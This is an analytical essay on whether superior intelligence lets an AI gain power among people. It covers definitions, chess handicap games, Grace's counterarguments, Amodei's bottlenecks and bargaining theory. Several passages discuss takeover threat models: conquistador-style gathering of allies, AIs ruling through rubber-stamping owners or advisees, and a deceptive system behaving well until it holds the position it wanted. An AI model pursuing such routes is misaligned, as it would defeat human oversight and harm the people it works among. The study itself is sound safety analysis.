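# Does Greater Intelligence Bring Real-World Success When Success Depends on Other People?

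## What is being asked, and what "intelligence" and "success" mean

People who think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree over how much a machine could achieve through intelligence alone. Some expect a mind much smarter or faster than ours to win at nearly everything people compete over, including trade and politics. Others reply that income, office and influence depend on what other people are willing to do, and that good reasoning does not guarantee their cooperation. The answer bears on how dangerous a very capable AI system would be and how much money it would make for its owner. The disagreement arises partly because the two sides use the word "intelligence" differently.

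In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. By the same reasoning, Patel concludes, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Redefining intelligence as skill with abstract ideas avoids that conclusion but raises another problem, because the most powerful people plainly do not have the most of that skill. Patel guesses, without giving data, that extreme power might correlate even less with this skill than with height.

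### Two definitions

Patel's opening definition has a respected precedent. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized more than 70 definitions of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this achievement definition, no survey or experiment could count against the claim that "intelligence brings power", because anyone who keeps failing to get what they want is by definition less intelligent.

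A defender can point out that Legg and Hutter wrote of many environments, while Stalin ruled in one. In a country where nobody feared him, he would lose most of his ability to get things done. That seems right, but it supports Patel's point, because it separates Stalin's intelligence from the office he held. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, an essay from an online forum on AI safety, makes the same distinction with a plainer example. An agent that loses its legs can achieve far fewer goals, yet it thinks as well as before. The essay proposes calling the ability to achieve goals "competence" and treating intelligence as one contributor to it, alongside senses, limbs, speed and memory. By this definition, a company can be more competent than any of its employees without being smarter than they are.

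Under the reasoning definition, intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems, so whether it brings power is a question of fact. Researchers can measure the skill with a test, measure income or office separately, and see whether the two are correlated. This skill, measured apart from its results, is called *cognitive capability*. *Success* means getting the outcomes one aims at, such as income, office, market share or influence. *Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes, including through other people's obedience or help.

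Cognitive capability includes social skills as well as book learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, objected to the narrower reading in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People say that it takes more than intelligence to succeed, he wrote, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys". Brains read a room and choose whom to flatter, and a machine might learn to do the same. Patel agrees that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has. But neither definition counts other people's willingness to obey as part of one mind's abilities, and Patel thinks power mostly comes from that willingness.

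Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a definition that sits between the two. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering events toward a chosen outcome. Predictions can be scored without knowing whether the predictor achieved any goal. For example, a forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance can be given the logarithm of 0.8 if it rains and the logarithm of 0.2 if it stays dry. Under this rule, forecasters maximize their expected average score over many days by reporting their honest probabilities. Steering can't be scored separately from success in this way, because it is judged by whether the chosen outcome happens. So the prediction half of their definition measures a capability, while the steering half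 comes close to measuring success.

### A related charge against the argument for AI risk

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), accuse the standard argument for AI risk of a similar slide. They reconstruct it with two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.

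The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence". In the premise about control, the word must mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, which includes stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. In the orthogonality thesis, it must mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

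Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A Go program with only the soldier's kind of skill stays inside the game and threatens nobody. A program that can look beyond the board could see that it would win more often by bribing its opponent or killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why such a program could not also see that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it could, the orthogonality thesis fails for the machines that were supposed to be dangerous. They add that they may be wrong, and that the risk deserves study anyway because the stakes are so high.

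The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal or other. Take a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It is able to ask whether it should want something else, but to compare two goals it needs a standard, and the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, keeping the present goal nearly always wins. (The exceptions are odd cases, such as a stronger machine offering a mountain of paperclips in return for a change of heart.)

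Müller and Cannon say the Go program should be able to reach certain moral thoughts, but Häggström distinguishes considering a claim from accepting it. A smarter agent is *less* likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. "Killing all humans has negative utility" is also false if utility means games of Go won. He accepts that the argument for AI risk fails in one case, where objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, and notes that a chance that they do would lower the risk without removing it.

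Häggström is more convincing on whether the argument is valid, since Müller and Cannon need something like that whole set of moral claims and do not defend it. But if intelligence is just skill at achieving goals, as his repair requires, then it is close to true by definition that a superintelligent machine would achieve its goals. The factual question becomes whether such a machine is a "realistic prospect". Someone still has to show that the training which makes machines better at code and mathematics also makes them better at achieving their goals among people, and Patel objects that the two are only loosely connected.

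### The chess comparison

One can argue that intelligence is powerful without defining it. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also on the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. Carlsen could give up a rook before the first move and would probably still win, unless the reader is a master. His skill makes up for missing resources, and the wider the gap in skill, the more pieces he can give up.

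They add an idea they call relative efficiency. Carlsen makes mistakes that a stronger chess program can find but an ordinary player cannot, so an ordinary player who thinks one of Carlsen's moves is bad should doubt their own analysis. They argue that a person facing a superintelligence should likewise assume that it has already noticed any flaw in its plans that a human can see.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested how far skill makes up for missing pieces by playing the chess program Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. A 400-point lead in chess ratings means roughly ten-to-one odds of winning. Stockfish is rated about 3550 and titotal about 1100, so the formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million on equal terms. With Stockfish missing its queen, he won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and trading pieces whenever he could. With two bishops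 missing, he won about half. With a rook missing, he needed about 50 games to win one. He concluded that some disadvantages are too big for any amount of skill to overcome.

Stockfish assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, which leaves it little to try from a lost position. One reader of titotal's essay pointed out that the handicap versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, assume a strong but fallible opponent and do far better. In November 2025 such a version gave up a rook in 31 slow games, most of them against strong club players and masters, with prize money to encourage the humans to play seriously. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. A few months later it gave up its queen in return for a knight, in games of about three minutes a side. More than a dozen grandmasters and international masters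 each played it in a series of games, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists only one who finished ahead, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, by 20 to 14. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the challenge, expects the program to do worse the more time the players have.

In chess, then, skill can make up for having fewer pieces. How many fewer depends on the time available, how well the stronger player understands the weaker one, and how well the weaker player can use the pieces they have. titotal quotes an estimate by Kaufman that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a master and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. This estimate supports worries about AI more than titotal's own games do, since humans facing a superintelligence might, like the eight-year-old, gain little from having more resources.

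In chess and Go, players control their pieces without needing anyone's trust or consent. Patel thinks games like these have trained our intuitions badly. An engine's wins are good evidence about contests in which each side already commands its own forces, but much weaker evidence about those in which most of the forces belong to third parties who can refuse.

### Three questions

"Does intelligence bring success?" can mean any of these:

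- Do smarter individuals do better than other individuals?
- Do smarter groups do better than other groups?
- Would a system far above the human range do better than everyone?

The answers can differ, and a good deal of confused argument comes from using evidence about one to settle another.

Evidence about individuals is usually reported as a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together. The *standard deviation* (SD) is the unit of spread used to interpret it. IQ tests set the average at 100 and one SD at 15 points, so about 16% of people score above 115 and about 2% above 130. If test scores and income had a correlation of 0.5, people 2 SD above average on the test would be, on average, 1 SD above average in income, though many individuals would be far above or below that.

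Patel's puzzle can arise even when intelligence and success are highly correlated. The doctor and writer Gregory Lewis, in *Why the tails come apart* (2015), imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and on nothing else, and that the two are unrelated. Each then has a correlation of about 0.7 with wealth, higher than social scientists usually find for anything. Someone 4 SD above average in intelligence, about one person in 30,000, will typically be average in conscientiousness, and so about 2.8 SD above average in wealth, or one in 400. Conversely, a person with one-in-a-million wealth would typically be about 3.4 SD above average in intelligence, and a few hundred others in the same million would be at least as smart. So the fact that physicists are not running the world is roughly what we would expect even if intelligence helped a great deal. One of Patel's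 readers made the same point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

Intelligence can matter more for a group's success than for an individual's, because a clever person's ideas also benefit other people. Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, notes that test scores correlate much more strongly with national prosperity than with individual income. AI makes the distinction between an individual and a group less clear, since one model can run as thousands of copies that share information.

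The amount anyone can gain from a single trade is limited. If a seller would accept anything over $6,000 for a car and a buyer would pay up to $10,000, the *surplus* from the sale is the difference, $4,000. The price only determines how they divide it. A brilliant negotiator might get nearly all of the $4,000, or find another trade with a bigger surplus, but cannot get $5,000 from this one, because the other side would be better off walking away.

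The question about a system far more intelligent than any human has become less remote. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies.

No human data extend that far, and extrapolating from humans gives opposite answers depending on how the ingredients of success combine. In Lewis's model they add up, so a machine 20 SD above average in intelligence and average in everything else would be 14 SD above average in wealth, richer than any human who has ever lived. But some ingredients may be indispensable, however intelligent the agent is. If it can't own property, sign a contract or hold office, and nobody who can will act for it, its extra intelligence will gain it very little.

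## The argument that power comes from society, and the replies

Introductions to AI risk often begin with the argument that humans dominate other animals because humans are smarter, so a machine smarter than humans will dominate humans. Katja Grace disputes this explanation of human power in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), arguing that people are powerful largely because they share their discoveries and accumulate them over generations. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) If so, an AI could be smarter than any individual and still be much weaker than humanity.

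Grace, who studies the future of AI at the project AI Impacts, calls the risk a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a modern American of average ability. Alice could spend a whole day fetching one pot of water. Bob can have drinks shipped from other continents, buy furniture and electronics, and look up almost anything. His comforts came from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and the people who lived between them. He also benefits from better coordination through banks, instant messaging and the internet, whereas Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace writes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you almost nothing, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

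The economist Glen Weyl goes further. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system rather than a machine.

The example of Alice and Bob shows that living in a rich society matters more than being clever. It doesn't show how much cleverness matters to someone who already lives in one, and a new AI would start out in Bob's society. Grace anticipates this objection and replies that modern geniuses live much as other modern people do, because most of what is good in anyone's life comes from what society produces together, and their own work earns them only a small share of it. Someone twice as smart as everyone else can buy a larger share but can't buy technology that is twice as good, because nobody sells it.

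Her other main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. Grace guesses that without a few particular people, the project might have taken twice as much labor, and that the most likely candidates did more managing than science. She concludes that anyone who expects a machine somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than such a project is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

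That factor is based on the total number of people, most of whom were building and running plants rather than working on physics. A machine would have had to match a much smaller number of scientists. But the rest of the workforce supports Grace's argument in another way, because even a perfectly designed bomb could not have been built without the plants.

She notes an exception in a footnote. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then humanity as a whole can't solve one either. The first machine to do so surpasses all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best human mathematician. Her argument works for achievements that add up from many people's efforts, but not for those that depend entirely on the best single performer.

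### What copies change

Von Neumann was one extra person, but a company can run many copies of an AI model it has trained. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could then run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or divide up a project. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

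One of Patel's readers made a similar reply. The reader argued that humans on the savannah needed a large group to be powerful, but a single AI is already a group because it can copy itself and transfer its memories. The reader added that AIs face fewer barriers in communicating with each other than with people. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had already coordinated in large numbers.

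Grace grants most of this. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat people at absorbing humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. She admits that the mistake about where human power comes from may then make little difference to the outcome. She also thinks the total amount of AI thinking matters a great deal. AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilizations probably could.

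Copies would still depend on the rest of society for some things. Much of what people know isn't written down, because they learn it by imitating habits or working alongside each other. A factory also contains its designers' knowledge, which its owner can use but couldn't write down. Grace thinks AI systems could learn from these sources too, if people gave them the same opportunities humans have.

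She also doubts that the copies would keep their discoveries to themselves. A modern household doesn't try to build up a private stock of technology, because it gets far more by selling its labor and buying what others make. If AI systems are in the same position, their discoveries will mostly add to the technology everyone shares, and their main source of power will be their wages. But they probably won't receive any, because they belong to someone and don't need pay to motivate them. An AI might still gain a little influence, for example by writing advertisements that satisfy the client and also slightly further its own goals.

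Meanwhile, people would have better tools. Grace points out that an AI system making art by itself would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had AI tools. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this idea furthest in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. They accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to the machine's speed, which they think few real tasks require.

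That argument seems to skip a step. If an adviser's judgment is better than yours on every point of a task, you add nothing to the partnership, whether the adviser's advantage comes from speed or from something else. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to claim that such tasks are rare, which they do predict.

### Rights, roles and trust

Narayanan and Kapoor separate an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the fear of losing control of AI as an argument with two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence are mostly pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop it from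 turning into dangerous power. Computer security already follows a similar rule, giving each user or program only the access its task requires.

Grace makes a similar point about *affordances*, meaning what a society permits an agent to do, such as own property, sign contracts or hold office. A modern person's power varies enormously with whether they have a job, an audience, citizenship or the presidency. She imagines a world with many AI systems that can't vote or own anything, aren't paid and are widely distrusted. They might be smarter than everyone around them and still gain little power. The one constant danger she sees in that world is that persuasive machines might convince people that AIs are an oppressed minority and deserve more.

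Patel applies the idea to heads of government. He writes that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and that government gives him a lot of authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, had no such authority and died in poverty, although Patel thinks that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The argument explains a president's power well, but it explains less about how someone becomes president, which depends partly on skill at campaigning.

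Grace argues more generally, under the heading "Intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage", that intelligence helps in gaining power and resources, but so do money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination. AI systems may start with few of these other advantages. People who expect them to win anyway must believe that greater intelligence eventually outweighs a disadvantage in everything else, and Grace knows of no reason to believe this.

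Suppose Charlotte is smarter than David, but David has more control over events. The theory that control tends to bring more control predicts that David will pull further ahead, while the theory that intelligence tends to win over time predicts that Charlotte will overtake him. Grace finds both theories questionable.

Grace's evidence is informal. She says that elephants don't rule gnats, and that Mensa, the society for people with very high test scores, isn't a major force in the world. Writers, actors and comedians often become very successful by displaying their cleverness, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich and famous. Grace suggests that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it ought to be at least as powerful as showing it off.

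Elephants aren't trying to rule gnats, though, and Mensa selects for test scores, not ambition. The point about performers is more interesting, but Grace admits that it may only reflect which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

Grace uses chess ratings to answer another objection, that humans are so alike in ability that comparing them reveals nothing about a much smarter machine. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, and she puts the gap between amateur play and random moves at between 400 and 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach world-champion level until 1997. So the human range is wide, at least in chess, and comparisons within it carry some information, though they can't show what happens far above it.

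Distrust also reduces the value of AI systems. Grace argues that people don't understand these systems well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. A system is worth less to its user if its goals are slightly wrong, because it does the job less well, but also if its goals are right and nobody can confirm it.

Suppose an AI agent would earn a firm $300,000 a year more than an employee with ordinary software, but the managers see a 1% chance each year that it will cause a loss of $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so they keep the employee. If the agent's advantage rises to $1 million a year, they should take the risk. Distrust therefore raises the advantage AI must offer before firms will use it, but doesn't rule out its use, and Grace accepts that AI systems might be useful enough for people to take the risk. Managers who underestimate the danger, or who are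 losing customers to less careful rivals, will take it sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI systems will have to earn trust by performing reliably at less important decisions before anyone lets them make consequential ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips ignored traffic laws to save time, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

But a system that understood this could behave well until it had the position it wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can inspect a system's internal workings and better AI also improves the detection of deception. They may be right, but then safety depends on how good those checks are. People tend to trust those with good records, so they would also tend to trust a deceptive system with an excellent one.

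They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that existing tests of AI persuasion involve only very small sacrifices, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Even if they are right, this offers limited protection, because an agent that wants power can look for people who would gain by helping it.

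### Waiting for other people

An AI that everyone trusted would still have to wait for things. Amodei explains why with an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five limits:

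- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, people take time to answer, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
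- **Constraints from humans.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, people are slow to change their habits, and governments are hard to move.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Grace's version is that some tasks have little *headroom*, because people already do them about as well as anyone could.

The first limit can be strict. Suppose a job takes 90 days of work that an AI can do and 10 days of waiting for other people. If the AI does its part a thousand times faster, the 90 days become about two hours, but the whole job still takes 10.09 days, so it is only about 9.9 times faster. No speed-up of the AI's part can make the job 10 times faster, because the 10 days of waiting remain.

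In general, if waiting takes up a fraction *w* of the job and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times faster. This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. The last column below shows what happens if the AI also cuts the waiting from 10 days to 5.

| Speed-up of the AI's part | Whole job, 10 days of waiting | Whole job, 5 days of waiting |
|---|---|---|
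| 10 times | 5.3 times faster | 7.1 times faster |
| 100 times | 9.2 times faster | 16.9 times faster |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times faster | 19.6 times faster |
| 1,000,000 times | just under 10 times faster | just under 20 times faster |

Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold speed-up raises overall speed by less than 1% if the waiting stays the same, whereas halving the waiting nearly doubles overall speed. At that point, a smart agent would put its effort into needing fewer approvals or finding people who answer sooner.

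Amodei expects something like this. He thinks other factors will heavily limit intelligence at first, and that over time it will find ways around many of them, but not around physical laws. An AI might work out how to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals. It might also help improve the clinical trial system or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

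He also thinks people sometimes blame outside limits for delays that better thinking would have shortened. CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, comes from an immune system in bacteria that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. He argues that such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. That estimate is an educated guess by someone who used to work in biology and now sells AI, but the CRISPR example is fair, because slow bacterial growth didn't cause the delay.

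Some readers think he concedes too much to the limits. One reply in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* on LessWrong asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but this doesn't show that a way exists, and someone would still have to find one for any particular bottleneck.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view in their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so a system can't remove them just by improving its own design. A law on clinical trials, for example, stays the same however well the software works. It is less clear that the argument holds for limits that depend on what people decide, since a more capable system might be better at changing their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor say their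 whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly.

The arithmetic also applies only to one project at a time. An AI can work on one project while it waits for an answer on another, and a million copies can wait for answers at once. Waiting therefore limits how soon a given project finishes more than how many projects finish in a year, as long as there are enough people to answer. If all the copies need a decision from the same office, their progress depends on how fast that office decides. Human reviewers can create the same limit in software firms where AI writes code faster than people can check it.

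### Cortés and his local allies

The replies so far have mostly been about how AI systems might need people less, but they might also be good at getting people to help them. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, that a few European conquerors of the early 1500s got people to help them on an enormous scale.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the Aztec Empire's population at about 6 million. Cortés fought some local groups and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In the capital, Tenochtitlán, he took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. An uprising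 then drove him out of the city with heavy losses. He came back in May 1521 and won with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He promised to meet the emperor in peace, captured him at the meeting, and gave orders through him for months. He later allied with some Inca generals. Afonso, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He too had local allies, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

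European weapons mattered, but Kokotajlo doubts they were enough. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the other factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror wins a battle, gains allies, and uses them in the next battle.

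He adds that people obey whichever claimant they expect others to obey. This fits Patel's view that power is authority. If authority depends partly on what people expect of each other, a person can gain it by changing those expectations, or capture an emperor and use his authority for a while.

Some readers objected that disease explained the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés was well into his campaign, that it struck his allies too, and that plague played no part in Afonso's success. Others pointed out that many of the native peoples were enemies of one another and sought allies for their own purposes, so one could say that the Tlaxcalans, who joined Cortés against the Aztecs, were using him. The Spanish also left most local power structures in place at first and governed through local elites, partly because they didn't speak the languages. But they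 later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled the whole region, which suggests that people can have good reasons to help a newcomer and still be worse off in the end.

The examples of Cortés and Pizarro also suffer from selection bias. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas without finding much and then died, and that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly met the same fate.

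The conquests are good evidence that a small group of outsiders can win the cooperation of very large numbers of people, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence. Nothing suggests that the Spanish were smarter than the Aztecs, and Kokotajlo attributes their skill to experience from earlier conquests, which no AI would have. He suggests that greater intelligence might serve the same purpose, which is plausible, but the conquests don't show that it would. The conquerors could also sign treaties and claim to speak for a king, which an AI can't easily do in its own name. Kokotajlo thinks the claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences.

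### Acting through owners and firms

An AI might not need authority of its own if it works for someone who already has it. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI argued that an AI with almost any goal could get money and then pay or persuade people "to be its hands".

Companies offer an easier route because they can already own property, sign contracts and go to court, and their owners can hand as much of the work and management to AI systems as they like. Patel expects this to matter more than one machine outthinking everybody. He forecasts that automated firms will "outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways", presumably through lower costs and better products.

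At first, the power would go to the owners. That fits Grace's expectation that AI systems will work without wages, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the bigger danger is people using AI for their own ends. How long the owners keep that power depends on how closely they supervise. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when a human has to approve every action, usually either the human starts approving without checking or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor, so they prefer audits and monitoring. An owner who signs whatever the system proposes still has the legal authority, but the system is making the decisions. Kokotajlo imagines this happening to a whole country, where people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up ruling through the humans who obey them.

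Grace uses corporations to question the whole argument for AI risk. Large corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, seek power and do things far beyond any individual's ability, yet people don't generally expect them to destroy the world. She allows that one reason may be that the humans who make up corporations can restrain them to some extent. Employees can refuse an order, report it or quit. A fully automated firm would have no employees to resist in these ways, so the record of ordinary corporations is only partly reassuring.

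### Which steps survive

Grace is right that humanity's power comes mainly from shared knowledge and cooperation, so one machine somewhat smarter than a person would not outdo a whole society at work that needs many people. This holds even if AI systems can be copied, but the copies could form a society of their own. Their power would then depend at least as much on their number and how well they worked together as on how smart each one was.

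Her claims about rights and trust are strongest for an AI that must act in its own name among people who are wary of it. They are much weaker for an AI whose owner lets it act through a company, or one that can offer people something they want. The limit set by waiting holds exactly for a single job whose delays nobody can shorten, but many delays come from rules and habits that people can change.

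Intelligence also seems to be one advantage among several. But Grace's examples don't show how large that advantage would become at levels far above the human range. The conquest cases don't show this either, because the conquerors weren't smarter than the people they defeated.

Patel's forecast best withstands these objections. An automated firm would have legal standing from the start and could run as many copies as it could afford. But it would still have to sell to customers who could refuse, so its profits would depend on how much they gained from dealing with it and what else they could buy.

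## What bargaining and trade theory allow a smarter or faster party to gain

Economists can work out the most a seller can earn from customers who are free to refuse. This limit depends on what the customers could do instead of buying, so it is the same for a brilliant seller as for a dull one.

Suppose a buyer values a machine part at $100 and a seller can make it for $60. The surplus is $40, and neither side can gain more than that. Now suppose a rival can make the same part for $65. If the first seller asks for $70, the buyer can get the part from the rival for a little over $65. The first seller therefore has to charge about $65 and gains only $5. The buyer keeps the other $35, even if they bargain badly.

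Intelligence can raise the seller's maximum gain by improving what it offers, but only if this widens its lead over the next-best supplier. If better engineering cuts the first seller's cost to $20, it can gain $45 against the same rival. But if the rival hires equally good engineers, or an equally good AI system, and cuts its own cost to $25, the gain falls back to $5.

The ceiling also applies to each sale separately. A seller that makes $5 on each of a billion parts earns $5 billion, and all its customers are better off for buying from it. So the theory allows a very capable AI firm to become enormously rich, but only by offering people things they prefer to their alternatives.

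An outside offer helps a bargainer only if it is better than the deal she would otherwise get, as Muthoo (2000) explains in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. Suppose Aruna would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they will probably agree on £60,000. An offer of £59,000 from someone else doesn't help Aruna, because Mohan knows she would rather have his £60,000. With an outside offer of £65,000, she can make Mohan match it without any bargaining skill.

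### Patience and speed

The parties still have to agree on how to divide the surplus. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reports that economists for years tended to attribute the division to a vague "bargaining ability". In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein published a model that gives an exact division without using that concept.

In the model, two parties take turns proposing how to split the surplus. A party that rejects an offer makes its own one round later. Each party values money less the later it arrives, and its *discount factor* is the fraction of the value that remains after a one-round delay. If party 1's discount factor, *d1*, is 0.95, then a dollar one round from now is worth 95 cents to it today. Party 2's discount factor is *d2*.

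Let *x* be the share party 1 demands when it makes the offer, and *y* the share party 2 demands when its turn comes. Party 2 will accept anything at least as good as refusing and getting *y* a round later, so party 1 leaves it exactly that much: 1 − *x* = *d2* × *y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = *d1* × *x*. Solving the two equations gives the share of whoever moves first:

*x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*)

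If both discount factors are 0.95, the first mover gets 0.05/0.0975, or about 51%. If party 1 moves first with a discount factor of 0.99 and party 2's is still 0.95, party 1 gets 0.05/0.0595, or about 84%. Moving first would raise the less patient party's share only from 16% to 17%. The two sides agree at once, because both can see what would happen if they didn't.

The formula includes each party's patience but not their cleverness, partly because the model assumes that both sides reason perfectly. Binmore and colleagues follow the mathematician John Nash in assuming that the bargainers are "equal in bargaining skill", so their theory doesn't predict how much a skilled bargainer would take from a poor one. It does show that skill at this particular game can gain a bargainer only a little, because an opponent who knows what refusing is worth to them, and won't accept less, does no worse against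 a genius than against anyone else.

There is good experimental evidence that patience matters. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) had people bargain by alternating offers in a single session. Each refusal delayed payment by a week for some people and a month for others. The researchers assigned these delays at random and told both sides about them. As the theory predicts, people with the shorter delay got better deals.

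The advantage was much smaller when everyone had to wait an extra week for any payment, which suggests it came mostly from people's strong preference for money today. Kim and colleagues also measured some participants' patience and found no robust link between it and how they bargained. The other side's beliefs about your patience may matter more than your actual patience.

People also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* found that a model in which people tend to refuse unequal offers fit its data best. If a machine demanded the 99% of the surplus that the formula gives it, people would probably refuse often.

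Patience depends largely on circumstances. Muthoo points out that someone who has been out of work for a long time may accept almost any wage, and that a union can hold out longer if it has built up a strike fund. Margaret Thatcher's government had the British Coal Board store a year's worth of coal before it took on the miners' union. Muthoo adds that fear of losing the deal also weakens a bargainer. Losing one deal matters much less to a firm that makes a million a year than to a family buying a house. An AI system working for a rich company would have both advantages even if it weren't smart.

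When offers follow each other almost instantly, party 1's share of the surplus approaches *r2*/(*r1* + *r2*), where *r1* and *r2* are the parties' discount rates. (For a short round of length *t*, 1 − *d* is about *r* × *t*, and the *t* cancels.) A party that discounts the future at 1% a year gets 10/11 of the surplus when bargaining with one that discounts it at 10%.

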